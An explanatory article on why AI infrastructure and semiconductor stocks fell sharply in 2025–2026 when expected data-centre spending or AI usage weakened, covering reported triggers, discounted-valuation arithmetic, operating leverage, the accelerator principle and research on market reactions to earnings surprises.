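# Why AI infrastructure stocks fall sharply when expected data-centre spending or AI usage weakens

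## AI infrastructure shares and their falls in 2025 and 2026

AI infrastructure stocks are shares of companies that sell or rent out the chips, memory, networking gear, servers, data centres and computing time that artificial intelligence runs on. Their prices have swung widely since January 2025. The usual measure is the PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks 30 large chip companies. The SOX more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its peak on June 22, 2026, and by December 4 it had fallen 36% from that peak. It fell more than 10% on each of two days in November.

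### From a user's dollar to a chip factory

Model developers, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train AI models and sell access to them. When someone pays for a ChatGPT subscription, some of the money covers salaries and other costs. A large part goes on computing, much of which model developers rent from cloud companies.

Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies that build their own data centres. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), and Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, also counts the smaller Oracle as an important provider. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that rent out AI computing and usually borrow heavily to build it. Hyperscalers are among their customers. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) mentions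 Microsoft's oversight of data-centre projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale, so money can pass through two cloud companies before it reaches hardware makers.

The cloud company buys servers assembled by Dell Technologies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro Computer, and hyperscalers also order directly from Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta. Server makers spend most of what they charge on parts, and the most expensive parts of an AI server are usually its processors. Nvidia designs most of those, and AMD is its nearest rival. Broadcom and Marvell design chips that move data between processors, and they help large cloud companies design their own processors. Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung make memory chips in their own factories.

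Nvidia and AMD have no factories for their processors, so they pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Intel both designs and makes chips. TSMC buys its machines from companies such as ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Smaller amounts of data-centre spending go to other suppliers, such as Corning for optical products and Constellation Energy for electricity.

In an example with invented round numbers, the model developer might spend 60 cents of a user's dollar on computing. The cloud company might put 35 of those cents towards the cost of its servers and use the rest for buildings, electricity, staff and profit. The server maker might then pay 32 cents to its suppliers, including 24 to the chip designer, which might pay 6 cents to the factory.

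The payments happen in almost the opposite order, though. A cloud company has to buy servers before anyone can use them, and it recovers the price from rent over the following years. Orders to Nvidia or TSMC this quarter therefore depend on how much computing the cloud companies expect to rent out later and how much money they can raise in the meantime. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the same link, in which revenue from AI software funds data-centre budgets, which then become orders for chips and machines.

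### The vocabulary of spending and results

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. Much of Amazon's capex is revenue for its suppliers, so investors in chip shares study cloud companies' spending plans as well as chip companies' own results.

Those plans are a form of guidance, a company's own forecast of its sales, profit or spending. In July 2026 TSMC reported higher profit and revenue than analysts had expected and raised its capex guidance. Its shares were down more than 3% the next afternoon, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

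A miss is a reported result or company forecast below what investors expected. A company whose sales grew by 40% has missed if analysts had forecast 45%. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) describes a bad few days at the end of October. Amazon reported revenue below analysts' estimates. Intel forecast a long slowdown in personal computer sales, and its shares then fell 29% in a day, their worst session on record. Shares can also fall after a company beats expectations. Ehsan notes that Broadcom has beaten estimates eight times in a row, yet its shares dropped 13% after the latest report.

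Backlog means orders or contracts that customers have signed but the supplier has not yet delivered and counted as revenue. Micron's chief executive disclosed in November that the company had already sold 75% of its 2027 manufacturing capacity, Deutscher reports. Any of that capacity sold under signed contracts is backlog. Micron's market value still fell more than 4.5% on November 25.

A drawdown is the percentage fall of a share or an index from its previous peak, however long the fall took. On December 4 the SOX fell 6.40% to close at 9,362.48, a drawdown of 36.0% from its record close of 14,634.72. It would have to rise 56% to return to that record, because the rise is measured from the lower level. Traders call a drawdown of more than 10% a correction and one of 20% or more a bear market.

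### The chip index in 2026

The SOX ended 2025 at 7,083.13. Chip shares fell on June 4, 2026, amid fresh doubts about whether the AI spending boom could last (Capelouto, 2026, *Chip stocks fall after extended rally*), but the SOX reached its record 18 days later, on June 22.

The index then fell 20.6% in July. It recovered some of that by the end of September, when it stood at 12,628.62, and then fell 15.36% in October and 11.70% in November. The SOX had not lost more than 10% in two consecutive months since the autumn of 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On November 30 it was still 33.26% above its end-2025 level. After the fall of December 4 it was about 32% above that level, but more than a third below its June peak.

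The index ended November 11.70% lower after large moves in both directions. Its three worst days (falls of 12.25% on November 5, 10.73% on November 20 and 7.88% on November 24) would by themselves have cut it by 28%, so the other sessions together must have raised it by about 22%.

These are closing figures, which often differ from those journalists report during the trading day. Before the close on November 5, Reuters reported that the SOX had fallen by as much as 11.2%; International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) gives the final fall as 12.25%. On November 13, the index recovered part of its loss before the close. *费城半导体指数日内跌6%* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, put it 6.03% down at 9,872.66, which implies a previous close near 10,506. It closed at 10,146.32, down about 3.4%. For November 20, the Associated Press's *Bruising sell-off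 in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) gives a fall of 10.7%, which agrees with Ehsan's 10.73%.

### The main falls since January 2025

A reported trigger is the news that journalists and analysts named at the time as the cause of a fall. They cannot ask every seller, and several pieces of news often arrive together, so their explanations are weaker evidence than closing prices. For example, Constantin (2026), in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, described the falls of July 1 and 2 as a move of money from chip shares into software shares. (The two falls, of 6.3% and 5.4%, compound to 11.4%, slightly less than the headline figure.) Analysts who spoke to ABC News instead named profit-taking (selling to lock in earlier gains), the cost of AI and the prospect of higher interest rates.

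Reports linked some of the falls to more specific causes. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) connects the October 22 fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite to companies' capital spending updates and earnings. For November 5, KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) cites worries about moratoriums on data centres after the US midterm elections. The November 24 fall is harder to explain. The German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) describes a loss of momentum one day after Wall Street's strongest session since April 2025.

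| Date | Fall | Reported trigger | About AI spending or usage? | Account of the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 27, 2025 | Nvidia, about 17% | A capable, cheaply trained model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Yes | Widely reported |
| April 3, 2025 | SOX, about 10% | New US import tariffs | No | KIRO 7 |
| July 1–2, 2026 | SOX, 6.3% then 5.4% | Money moving from chip shares to software shares | No | Constantin |
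| July 2026 (whole month) | SOX, 20.6% | Profit-taking, interest rates, doubts about the cost of AI | Partly | ABC News |
| October 22, 2026 | Nasdaq Composite, 2.58% | Capex updates and earnings | Yes | The News International |
| October 30, 2026 | Intel, 29% | Weak guidance for personal-computer sales | Only indirectly | Lang and Uberti |
| October 2026 (whole month) | SOX, 15.36% | Disappointing results and worry about AI costs late in the month | Partly | Lang and Uberti |
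| November 5, 2026 | SOX, 12.25% | Fear of limits on data-centre construction after the midterms | Yes | KIRO 7 |
| November 12, 2026 | Nvidia, 4.34% | Resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang | No | 每日经济新闻 |
| November 20, 2026 | SOX, 10.73% | Doubts about AI spending, the midterms, and Nvidia's future without Huang | Partly | Troise and Veiga |
| November 24, 2026 | SOX, 7.88% | Fading of the previous day's rally | Unclear | *Wall Street Schluss* |
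| November 2026 (whole month) | SOX, 11.70% | The November events above | Partly | Troise and Veiga |
| December 4, 2026 | SOX, 6.40% | A report that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months | Yes | Ehsan |

Intel's row is marked "only indirectly" because the company blamed weak computer sales partly on the price of memory chips, which the AI boom had driven up. There was other bad news on December 4 besides the OpenAI story. Nvidia said it would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report, and *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Choe, 2026) reported a weak update on the US job market.

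Alarming news about AI does not always move share prices far. The Nasdaq lost 147 points, less than 1%, when executives of AI companies called on September 14 for a slowdown in developing the technology (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026).

### The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia co-founder Huang resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud provider under investigation for alleged breaches of export controls. Nvidia's shares opened 13% lower on November 12 but closed only 4.34% down, according to CNA's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). Its rivals Broadcom and AMD rose more than 5% the same day, 每日经济新闻 reported.

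The following week was much worse, with Nvidia losing 23% of its value, or about $900 billion. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, calls this the largest one-week loss of market value on record. Phillips also mentions an examination of Nvidia's accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The share price fell 28%, from $173.73 before the resignation to a low of $125. Deutscher reports that Huang returned on November 23 and the shares jumped 30% in a day. The size and timing of the rebound are good evidence that the vacancy had lowered the price.

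The resignation cannot explain all of Nvidia's fall in November. The shares ended the month at $152.55, down 25.45% from about $205 at the end of October. They had already lost about 15% before the resignation, which was more than half of the month's loss in dollars.

The vacancy explains other companies' falls even less well. On November 16, when Nvidia fell 4.12%, Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). On November 20, Nvidia lost 13.8%, but Micron lost 13.9%, AMD 13.3% and Broadcom 12.1%. Troise and Veiga also list Corning and the power supplier Bloom Energy among that day's heavy losers. In the table, November 20 is therefore a mixed case, while November 12 is specific to Nvidia.

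### Uneven losses along the chain

The large cloud companies have often fallen much less than their suppliers. Reuters reported that during trading on November 5, Alphabet and Microsoft were down 2% and Amazon 2.5%, while Nvidia was down 9% and AMD 15%. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius were down 12% and 15%, and the data-centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each lost more than 14%. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell about 6%.

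The chip index (SOX) also fell at least twice as far as the broader technology market, measured by the Nasdaq Composite, on the three days for which both figures are available. It lost 12.25% on November 5, when the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, 10.73% on November 20, when the Nasdaq lost 5.3%, and 6.40% on December 4, when the Nasdaq lost 2.37%.

But companies at the same step can perform very differently. According to Ehsan, Nvidia lost 25.45% and Marvell 26.21% over the whole of November, while Broadcom lost 0.55%. The cloud companies don't always perform best either. On November 25, Amazon fell 3% and Oracle 5%, while two server makers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell, ended the day higher.

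## How share prices depend on profits years away

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and for a fast-growing company most of those profits lie years ahead. Investors value future profits less than money today, because they could earn a return on today's money in the meantime and because the profits may never come. The yearly return they require is called the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, an investor would pay 100 now for 110 in one year or 121 in two.

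### The present-value formula

The value of a company is the sum of its future profits, each discounted back to today:

V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …

V is the company's value today, P₁ is next year's profit, P₂ is the profit the year after, and r is the discount rate. Dividing V by the number of shares gives the value of one share. The formula assumes the company pays all its profit to shareholders. Real companies keep some to build factories or buy other companies, so analysts usually discount the cash that remains after such spending.

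Analysts forecast a few years in detail and then assume that profit grows at a steady rate, g, for ever. If the detailed forecast ends in year n, all the later profits together are worth Pₙ₊₁/(r − g) as of year n. Dividing that by (1 + r)ⁿ brings it back to today. (The shortcut works only if g is below r.)

A hypothetical company makes a profit of 10 now. Investors expect profit to grow 40% a year for four years and 4% a year after that, and they use a discount rate of 10%.

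| Year | Profit | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| 5 onwards | 40.0, then growing 4% a year | 454.8 |

The total is about 531, or 53 times current profit, and 86% of it comes from profits after year four. If investors expected only 4% growth from the start, the company would be worth 173, so two thirds of its value depends on four years of expected fast growth.

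Suppose investors now learn that fast growth will last three years instead of four. Profits for the next three years stay the same, but in year four profit grows by 4% instead of 40%. That leaves it 26% lower than investors had expected, and every later profit is also 26% lower because it grows from a smaller base. The value falls by 23%, to 407, even though the company could be reporting record profits at the time.

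| Years of fast growth | Discount rate | Value | Change from 531 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10% | 531 | |
| 3 | 10% | 407 | −23% |
| 2 | 10% | 310 | −42% |
| 5 | 10% | 688 | +30% |
| 4 | 11% | 450 | −15% |
| 4 | 9% | 644 | +21% |

### What "priced in" means

Investors call an event "priced in" when they already expect it and have paid for it. If the invented company grows exactly as they forecast, its profit rises 40% in the first year, from 10 to 14, but its share price rises only 7%, from 531 to 570, because the 531 already included the expected growth. Shareholders also receive the 14 of profit, which together with the 39 increase in share price gives them the 10% return they required.

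A company's share price jumps only when investors raise their forecasts for later years, and it can drop sharply when those forecasts fall. Rising sales are therefore a weak defence of a share price, because investors may have paid for growth that lasts several years longer.

Investors are rarely certain how long fast growth will last. They may think four years likely and three possible, in which case the share price lies between what the shares would be worth under each outcome. News moves the price by changing the odds. In the example, if investors went from being certain of four years to seeing an even chance of three or four, the price would fall by nearly 12%, even if fast growth did go on to last four years.

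### Interest rates and the reward for risk

The discount rate is the return on a safe investment plus the extra return investors demand for the risk of owning shares. Analysts usually use the yield on US government bonds, known as Treasuries, as the safe return. A share price can therefore fall because investors expect lower profits, because safe interest rates rise, or because investors demand a higher extra return for risk.

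The price alone is not enough to tell whether investors expect fewer years of fast growth or are applying a higher discount rate. A value of 407 is consistent with both three years of fast growth at a discount rate of 10% and the original four years at about 11.7%.

Safe interest rates are the easiest to check because bond prices are public. The yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from as low as 4.20% at the beginning of 2026 to 4.77% by September 3 (Veiga, 2026, *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease*). By the start of November, before the sell-off of November 5, it was 4.90% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

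A move of this size greatly affects the value of distant profits. In the example, the later profits are worth P₅/(r − g), and the gap between r and g is only 6 percentage points. Adding one point to the discount rate widens the gap to 7 and cuts the year-four value of those profits by a seventh. Discounting that value back to today at the higher rate reduces it further. A company whose profit never grows would lose only 9% of its value from the same change. If the whole rise in the Treasury yield from 4.20% to 4.90% had been added to the example's discount rate, taking it from 10% to 10.7%, the value would have dropped by about 11%.

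Chip shares nevertheless rose over that period. The SOX ended October about 51% above its level at the end of 2025, so higher expected profits, or a smaller reward for risk, must have outweighed the higher interest rates. Rising rates could plausibly have taken a tenth off chip shares over ten months, but they move too slowly to explain a fall of that size in an afternoon. On two of the worst days, September 3 and November 5, the ten-year yield changed by 0.02 and 0.06 points, and in the example a change of 0.06 points moves the value by about 1%.

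The reward investors demand for risk is harder to observe, since nobody quotes it. A common stand-in is the VIX, which tracks the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, because investors usually want more compensation for holding shares when they expect bigger swings. Comparing losses across companies also helps, because a rise in the reward for risk should hurt nearly all shares, while worse prospects for data-centre construction should hurt the suppliers' shares most.

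News that makes a company's 2029 profits look smaller usually makes them look less certain too, so investors lower their forecasts and raise the return they require at the same time.

### Fixed costs magnify changes in sales

After bad news, analysts often revise their forecasts of spending and sales, but profit usually changes by a larger percentage than sales do. Some costs, such as the parts in each server, rise and fall with sales. Others, such as a chip designer's research staff or a memory maker's factory, stay much the same in the short run. The effect of these fixed costs on profit is called operating leverage.

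A supplier with sales of 100, variable costs of 40 and fixed costs of 30 makes a profit of 30. If sales fall by 10%, variable costs fall to 36 but fixed costs stay at 30, so profit falls by 20%, to 24. If sales rise by 10%, profit rises by 20%.

Broadcom's results for the quarter it reported in June 2026 are an example of the upward case. Revenue grew 48% from a year earlier, while net income rose 88%, from $4.96 billion to $9.31 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours*). Fixed costs may explain only part of the difference, because taxes, interest and other items also affect net income.

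If the supplier's sales were permanently 10% lower and it never cut its fixed costs, its profit would be 20% lower each year, and so would its value. But a company facing years of weaker demand will normally cut staff or delay new factories, so operating leverage magnifies the fall in profit more in the first few years than later. Since most of the company's value comes from the later years, operating leverage probably adds less to a fall in the share price than it would if fixed costs were never cut.

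Whether a company owns factories is a poor guide to which shares fall furthest. Micron runs its own factories and AMD has none, yet Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that both were down about 14% during trading on November 5. Research spending is also a large fixed cost, so a company can have high operating leverage without owning factories.

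### The sell-off of November 5, 2026

In the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, voters backed many candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data-centre construction. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose 3% the next day, which Stanciuc describes as its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. But on November 5 the SOX fell 12.25% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%.

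That day Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives who is usually optimistic about technology shares, told investors that growth in the industry's capital spending would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But he predicted that growth would slow significantly into 2028 and that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never go ahead, Oreskovic reports. Ives said up to 20% could face a much longer regulatory process.

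As in the worked example, this revision leaves next year strong but removes a year or two of fast growth after it. Losing one year of that growth for certain would lower the invented company's value by 23%, and losing two would lower it by 42%. The actual fall of 12.25% corresponds to slightly more than an even chance of losing one year. The cancelled data centres imply a similar fall. If suppliers' profits were 10% lower in every future year, their value would fall by 10%, and operating leverage would make the fall somewhat larger.

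These calculations show that a reasonable response to the news could have caused a fall of this size. But the inputs are invented, and others would fit a fall of 5% or 30%, so the calculations do not establish that the fall was the right size. They also do not settle whether prices were too high to begin with. Ives published the note on the day of the fall, so it is better evidence of how one analyst's forecast changed than of what set off the selling.

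Higher interest rates do not explain the drop in AI infrastructure stocks, because the ten-year Treasury yield fell that day from 4.90% to 4.84%, which by itself should have raised share prices a little. General economic news does not explain it either. Stanciuc notes that fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits and that productivity had grown faster than economists expected.

Investors demanding a higher reward for risk is a more plausible explanation. The VIX rose more than 65% to 27.45, its largest one-day increase in over two years. In the example, a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the required return would produce the whole 12.25% fall with no change in expected profits. The same rise would lower the share price of a company with no growth by about 7%, so if investors became less willing to take risks in general, chip makers' shares would also fall more than those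 of slower-growing companies.

The pattern of losses suggests that investors demanding more reward for risk explained the smaller part of the fall. The large cloud companies fell much less than their suppliers that day, and less than the S&P 500. If investors had demanded more reward for risk everywhere, these big buyers of AI equipment should have fallen further, because their profits also lie largely in the future. Limits on data centres are bad for both groups but worse for the suppliers, because a cloud company that cannot build keeps the money it would have spent. AppLovin, an advertising technology company, gained 31% after good results.

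The market rose the day after the election and fell the following day, which is odd if the result caused the fall. Oreskovic's account partly explains the delay, since business leaders and analysts began to spell out the consequences only on Wednesday and Thursday. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on Wednesday that building in the United States would be harder. CoreWeave provides a better clue, because it is one of the companies most dependent on new data centres and its investors started selling before the wider market fell. During Thursday's trading its shares were down 9% on the day and 18% over two days, so they had already lost about 10% on Wednesday, while the Dow was rising.

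But McCormick also said that every hyperscaler was now considering whether to build outside the United States. Where export rules allow, Nvidia can sell processors to data centres abroad as easily as to those in Texas, so if some of the cancelled American projects moved abroad, its sales would fall by less than Ives's 10%. Investors who treated every lost American site as a lost order would have overestimated the damage to chip makers, though not to the companies that supply power and land in the United States.

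### Whether bad news hits harder than good news

For the invented company, the formula produces larger rises than falls from equal changes in the assumptions. An extra year of fast growth adds 30% to the value, while a lost year removes 23%. Cutting the discount rate by one percentage point adds 21%, while raising it by the same amount removes 15%. The formula therefore explains why AI shares move so much, but arguably not why they seem to respond more to bad news than to good.

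One reason shares in a popular company can fall more on bad news than they rise on good news is that the good news is often already in the price. Suppose investors put a 90% chance on four years of fast growth and a 10% chance on two, which makes the shares worth 508. The shares rise 4% to 531 if investors learn that growth will last four years, and fall 39% to 310 if they learn it will last only two. Investors have made no mistake here, even though the fall looks harsh beside the gain, because the gain is nine times as likely and the two balance on average.

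Growth stocks are shares with high prices relative to the company's accounting value, usually because investors expect fast growth. Skinner and Sloan (2002), in *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, compared companies' reported profits with analysts' forecasts and measured how share prices responded to the difference, called the earnings surprise. Profits at growth-stock companies were at least as likely to fall short of forecasts as to exceed them, and their share prices responded disproportionately to the shortfalls.

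If bad news is as common as good news and moves prices further, shareholders lose out on average. Skinner and Sloan used this to explain the old puzzle of why growth stocks return less over the long run than value stocks, whose prices are low relative to accounting value. In their account, investors are too optimistic about growth companies and correct the mistake abruptly when a company reports disappointing profits, which they call an "earnings torpedo" in their paper's subtitle.

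Later work casts doubt on the finding. Payne and Thomas, in *The Torpedo Effect*, examined 87,870 sets of quarterly results. They measured each share's return over the three days around the announcement, after subtracting the market's return, and compared it with the size of the earnings surprise. They then sorted the results into four groups:

- results more than 3 cents a share below the forecast
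- results 1 to 3 cents below it, which they called barely missing
- results from exactly on the forecast to 2 cents above it, which they called barely meeting
- results more than 2 cents above it

If there were a torpedo effect, shares in companies that barely missed analysts' forecasts would have worse returns than the small shortfall alone would predict. Payne and Thomas allowed for company size, the share's sensitivity to the market, the spread and age of analysts' forecasts, and the ratio of market value to accounting value. They also allowed for share prices responding more, per unit of surprise, to small surprises than to large ones, whether good or bad.

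The study found little evidence that investors punish small misses disproportionately, whether among high-growth companies, low-growth companies or companies that had met forecasts for several quarters in a row. In 39.8% of the cases where a company barely missed analysts' forecasts, its shares did better than the market over the three days. About 15% of all results barely missed forecasts and 39% barely met them, which suggests that managers still work hard to avoid small misses.

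The two papers address slightly different questions, as Payne and Thomas acknowledge. Skinner and Sloan did not claim that narrow misses in particular drew an unusually large response. Payne and Thomas made the more damaging criticism in an earlier paper, from 2003, which used the same kind of forecast data. When a company splits its shares, the data provider restates its old profits per share, and rounding can turn a small miss into an exact match with the forecast. Payne and Thomas reported that Skinner and Sloan's result disappeared after they corrected for such errors. High-growth companies still differed from others, but mostly when they met forecasts rather than when they missed them.

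Limits on short selling could also make share prices fall further on bad news. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. When shares are difficult or expensive to borrow, pessimists stay out of the market and the price mainly reflects optimists' views until bad news brings it down. But shares in companies as large as Nvidia are normally easy to borrow, so these limits should matter more for small neoclouds and data-centre operators.

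The evidence for a special penalty on growth shares is weak on balance, at least for quarterly profits. Neither paper tested news about customers' spending several years ahead, which investors were responding to on November 5. Some of the rises in 2026 were also as sharp as the falls. Nvidia, for example, gained 30% on the day its chief executive returned. Under the formula, shares in companies with distant profits should respond strongly in both directions.

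### Broadcom's falls after good results

A company can beat forecasts for the quarter just ended and still lose value if its report lowers expectations for later years. Suppose the invented company reports a first-year profit of 14.7 when investors expected 14. If investors kept the same growth forecasts, they would expect every later profit to be 5% higher too, and the share price would rise 5%. But if they also conclude from the report that fast growth will end a year early, the company is then worth 455 instead of 570, and its shares fall 20%.

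Broadcom had two such disappointments in 2026, as did Nortel, a telecom equipment maker, in 2000. Wheatley reports that Broadcom's June results beat forecasts for adjusted profit per share but fell slightly short on revenue, for the first time since December 2024. The September results beat forecasts on both measures, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026).

| | Reported June 3 | Reported September 2 |
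| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $22.19 billion (forecast $22.27 billion) | $29.59 billion (forecast $29.44 billion) |
| Adjusted profit per share | $2.44 (forecast $2.40) | $3.32 (forecast $3.24) |
| Revenue guidance for the next quarter | $29.4 billion (forecast $28.53 billion) | $34.8 billion (forecast $35.2 billion) |
| Share price the next morning | Down more than 14% before the market opened | Down 5.8%, then 4.2% |

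In June, Broadcom's shares fell by more than 14%, removing about $315 billion of market value, even though the company forecast about 3% more revenue for the next quarter than analysts expected. The $80 million revenue shortfall was far too small to explain that loss unless it changed investors' view of later years.

Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026) points to a forecast for a more distant period. In March Broadcom had forecast AI revenue of $100 billion for its 2027 financial year, up from $20.2 billion in 2025. In June it repeated that forecast, although investors had hoped for an increase. According to Wheatley, the shares fell only a little at first and dropped much further after the chief executive, Hock Tan, declined to forecast more than $100 billion. That sequence is unusually good evidence that expectations for 2027 drove the fall. Guidance of $16 billion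 for the next quarter's AI chip sales was also slightly below forecasts, although it was more than three times the figure a year earlier.

Broadcom's shares had also risen 15% in the two weeks before the report, after its rival Marvell announced strong results. Investors had in effect priced in a higher forecast, and when it did not come, the shares fell 14%, leaving them about 1% lower than before the rise. Other chip companies' shares fell as well, Marvell's by more than 6%, because Broadcom's forecast also indicates how much its customers intend to spend.

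In September the disappointment concerned nearer-term revenue. Broadcom (2026) announced revenue 86% higher than a year earlier, but its guidance for the following quarter was about 1% below the average forecast, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026). The German news agency report *AKTIE IM FOKUS 2* (dpa-AFX, 2026) called the same outlook optimistic. Both descriptions are accurate, because the guidance implied revenue growth of 18% in a single quarter, but investors had bought the shares expecting slightly more.

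(Ehsan gives a fall of 13% after Broadcom's latest report, but that figure fits the June report much better than the September one.)

Interest rates and the general market mood cannot explain the fall in Broadcom's shares on September 3. Veiga reports that the ten-year Treasury yield slipped that day, the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.4% and Nvidia gained 1.8%. Almost all other shares in the industry also rose.

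## How slower growth in AI usage can cut equipment orders

A cloud company needs enough equipment to handle its customers' usage, but most of that equipment is already in its data centres. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Dell earn money only when the company adds or replaces equipment, so their sales depend on both the level of usage and how fast it grows. Economists call this the accelerator principle, and it means orders can fall while usage is still rising quickly.

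### The formula and a worked example

orders = (growth rate + retirement rate) × installed capacity

Installed capacity is the equipment in place at the start of the year. The growth rate is the year's growth in usage, and the retirement rate is the share of equipment that owners scrap or switch off.

Suppose cloud companies start with a capacity of 100, retire a fifth of it each year and see usage grow 50%. They need 150 by the end of the year and have 80 left after retirements, so they order 70. They start the second year with 150 and retire 30. If usage grows 50% again, they order 105. If it grows 30%, they order 75, and if it grows 20%, they order 60, which is 14% less than in the first year even though usage is still rising.

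| Growth in usage from year two | Orders in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70 | 105 | 158 |
| 30% | 70 | 75 | 98 |
| 20% | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 30 |

Orders fall in the second year if growth drops below about 27%. If growth stays at 20%, orders recover to 72 in the third year, so the fall is short. But investors who bought shares expecting 50% growth had forecast orders of 158 for that year, more than twice as many. Even at 30% growth, when orders never fall, third-year orders are 38% below that forecast. This shortfall lowers the share price, and fixed costs make the percentage shortfall in profit even larger.

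The same arithmetic applies to TSMC's equipment suppliers. TSMC needs factory capacity in proportion to the number of chips it makes each year. If annual chip orders rise from 70 to 75 instead of to 105, it needs 7% more capacity instead of 50%. If it also replaces a tenth of its machines each year, its orders to machine makers such as ASML would be 71% lower than expected.

### Relaxing the assumptions

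The example relies on four assumptions that are not quite true: owners use all their equipment, suppliers can deliver any amount immediately, owners retire a fixed share each year, and a unit of usage always needs the same amount of equipment.

Spare capacity makes the fall in orders deeper. Suppose a tenth of the 150 is idle when the second year starts, so owners need only 135. If usage then grows 20%, they need 162. They have 120 left after retirements, so they order 42 instead of 60.

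Shortages have the opposite effect because unmet demand adds to later orders. Suppose customers wanted 170 after the first year, but suppliers could deliver only enough to reach 150. If the usage customers want then grows 20%, they need 204. They still have 120, so they order 84, and orders rise 20% instead of falling 14%.

A longer chip life reduces replacement orders, which are the steadier part of sales. If owners retire only a tenth of their equipment each year, orders fall 25%, from 60 to 45, when growth slows to 20%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that AI chips last several years but calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy". Owners can also keep old chips running when money is tight, which would probably happen just as growth slowed. If they switched from retiring a fifth of their equipment to retiring a tenth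 in the second year, orders would fall from 70 to 45.

The time it takes to build data centres delays the fall in equipment orders and then makes it larger. In an analysis of how fast AI computing can grow, Epoch AI notes that developers once rented small amounts of computing but now depend on new data centres and chip factories, and that lead times are getting longer. A cloud company therefore has to order for the usage it expects when a building opens. Suppose cloud companies expect 50% growth in the second year and take delivery of 105, but usage grows only 20%. They end the year with a capacity of 225 but need only 180. If usage grows another 20% in the third year, they order 36. Orders go from 70 to 105 to 36, peaking in the second year, when usage growth has already slowed.

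### Computing used, users and money paid

"AI usage" can mean the amount of computing that people and companies use, the number of users, or the money that customers pay. Equipment orders follow the amount of computing most directly, but investors often have to estimate it from user numbers and revenue, which are easier to find in company announcements.

The number of users is a poor guide to how much computing an AI company needs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly seventeenfold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. OpenAI had about one billion users worldwide at the time of the estimate, but only about half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users. The rest went to research and training new models, so a large part of its demand depends on how much it decides to spend on research, regardless of customer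 usage.

Revenue can overstate or understate growth in computing use. Free users and OpenAI's own researchers use computing without paying for it, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the researchers' use of coding agents (AI programs that write and test software over many steps) has recently doubled about every month. If a developer halves its prices and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays flat while the computing used may double. The fall of December 4 followed a report that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months, but flat revenue does not show that its computing use had stopped growing. Revenue still matters because someone eventually has to pay for the equipment.

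### The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on January 27, 2025. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* notes that the loss of market value was more than double the previous one-day record, which Nvidia had set itself the September before. (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure.)

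The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek said R1 matched OpenAI's o1, and Fortune (2025) mentions reports that it had cost a fraction as much to develop. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* reports that DeepSeek also planned to charge other companies less than a tenth of Anthropic's price to use an earlier model, V3. If a good model needed so little computing, perhaps the cloud companies had ordered too many chips.

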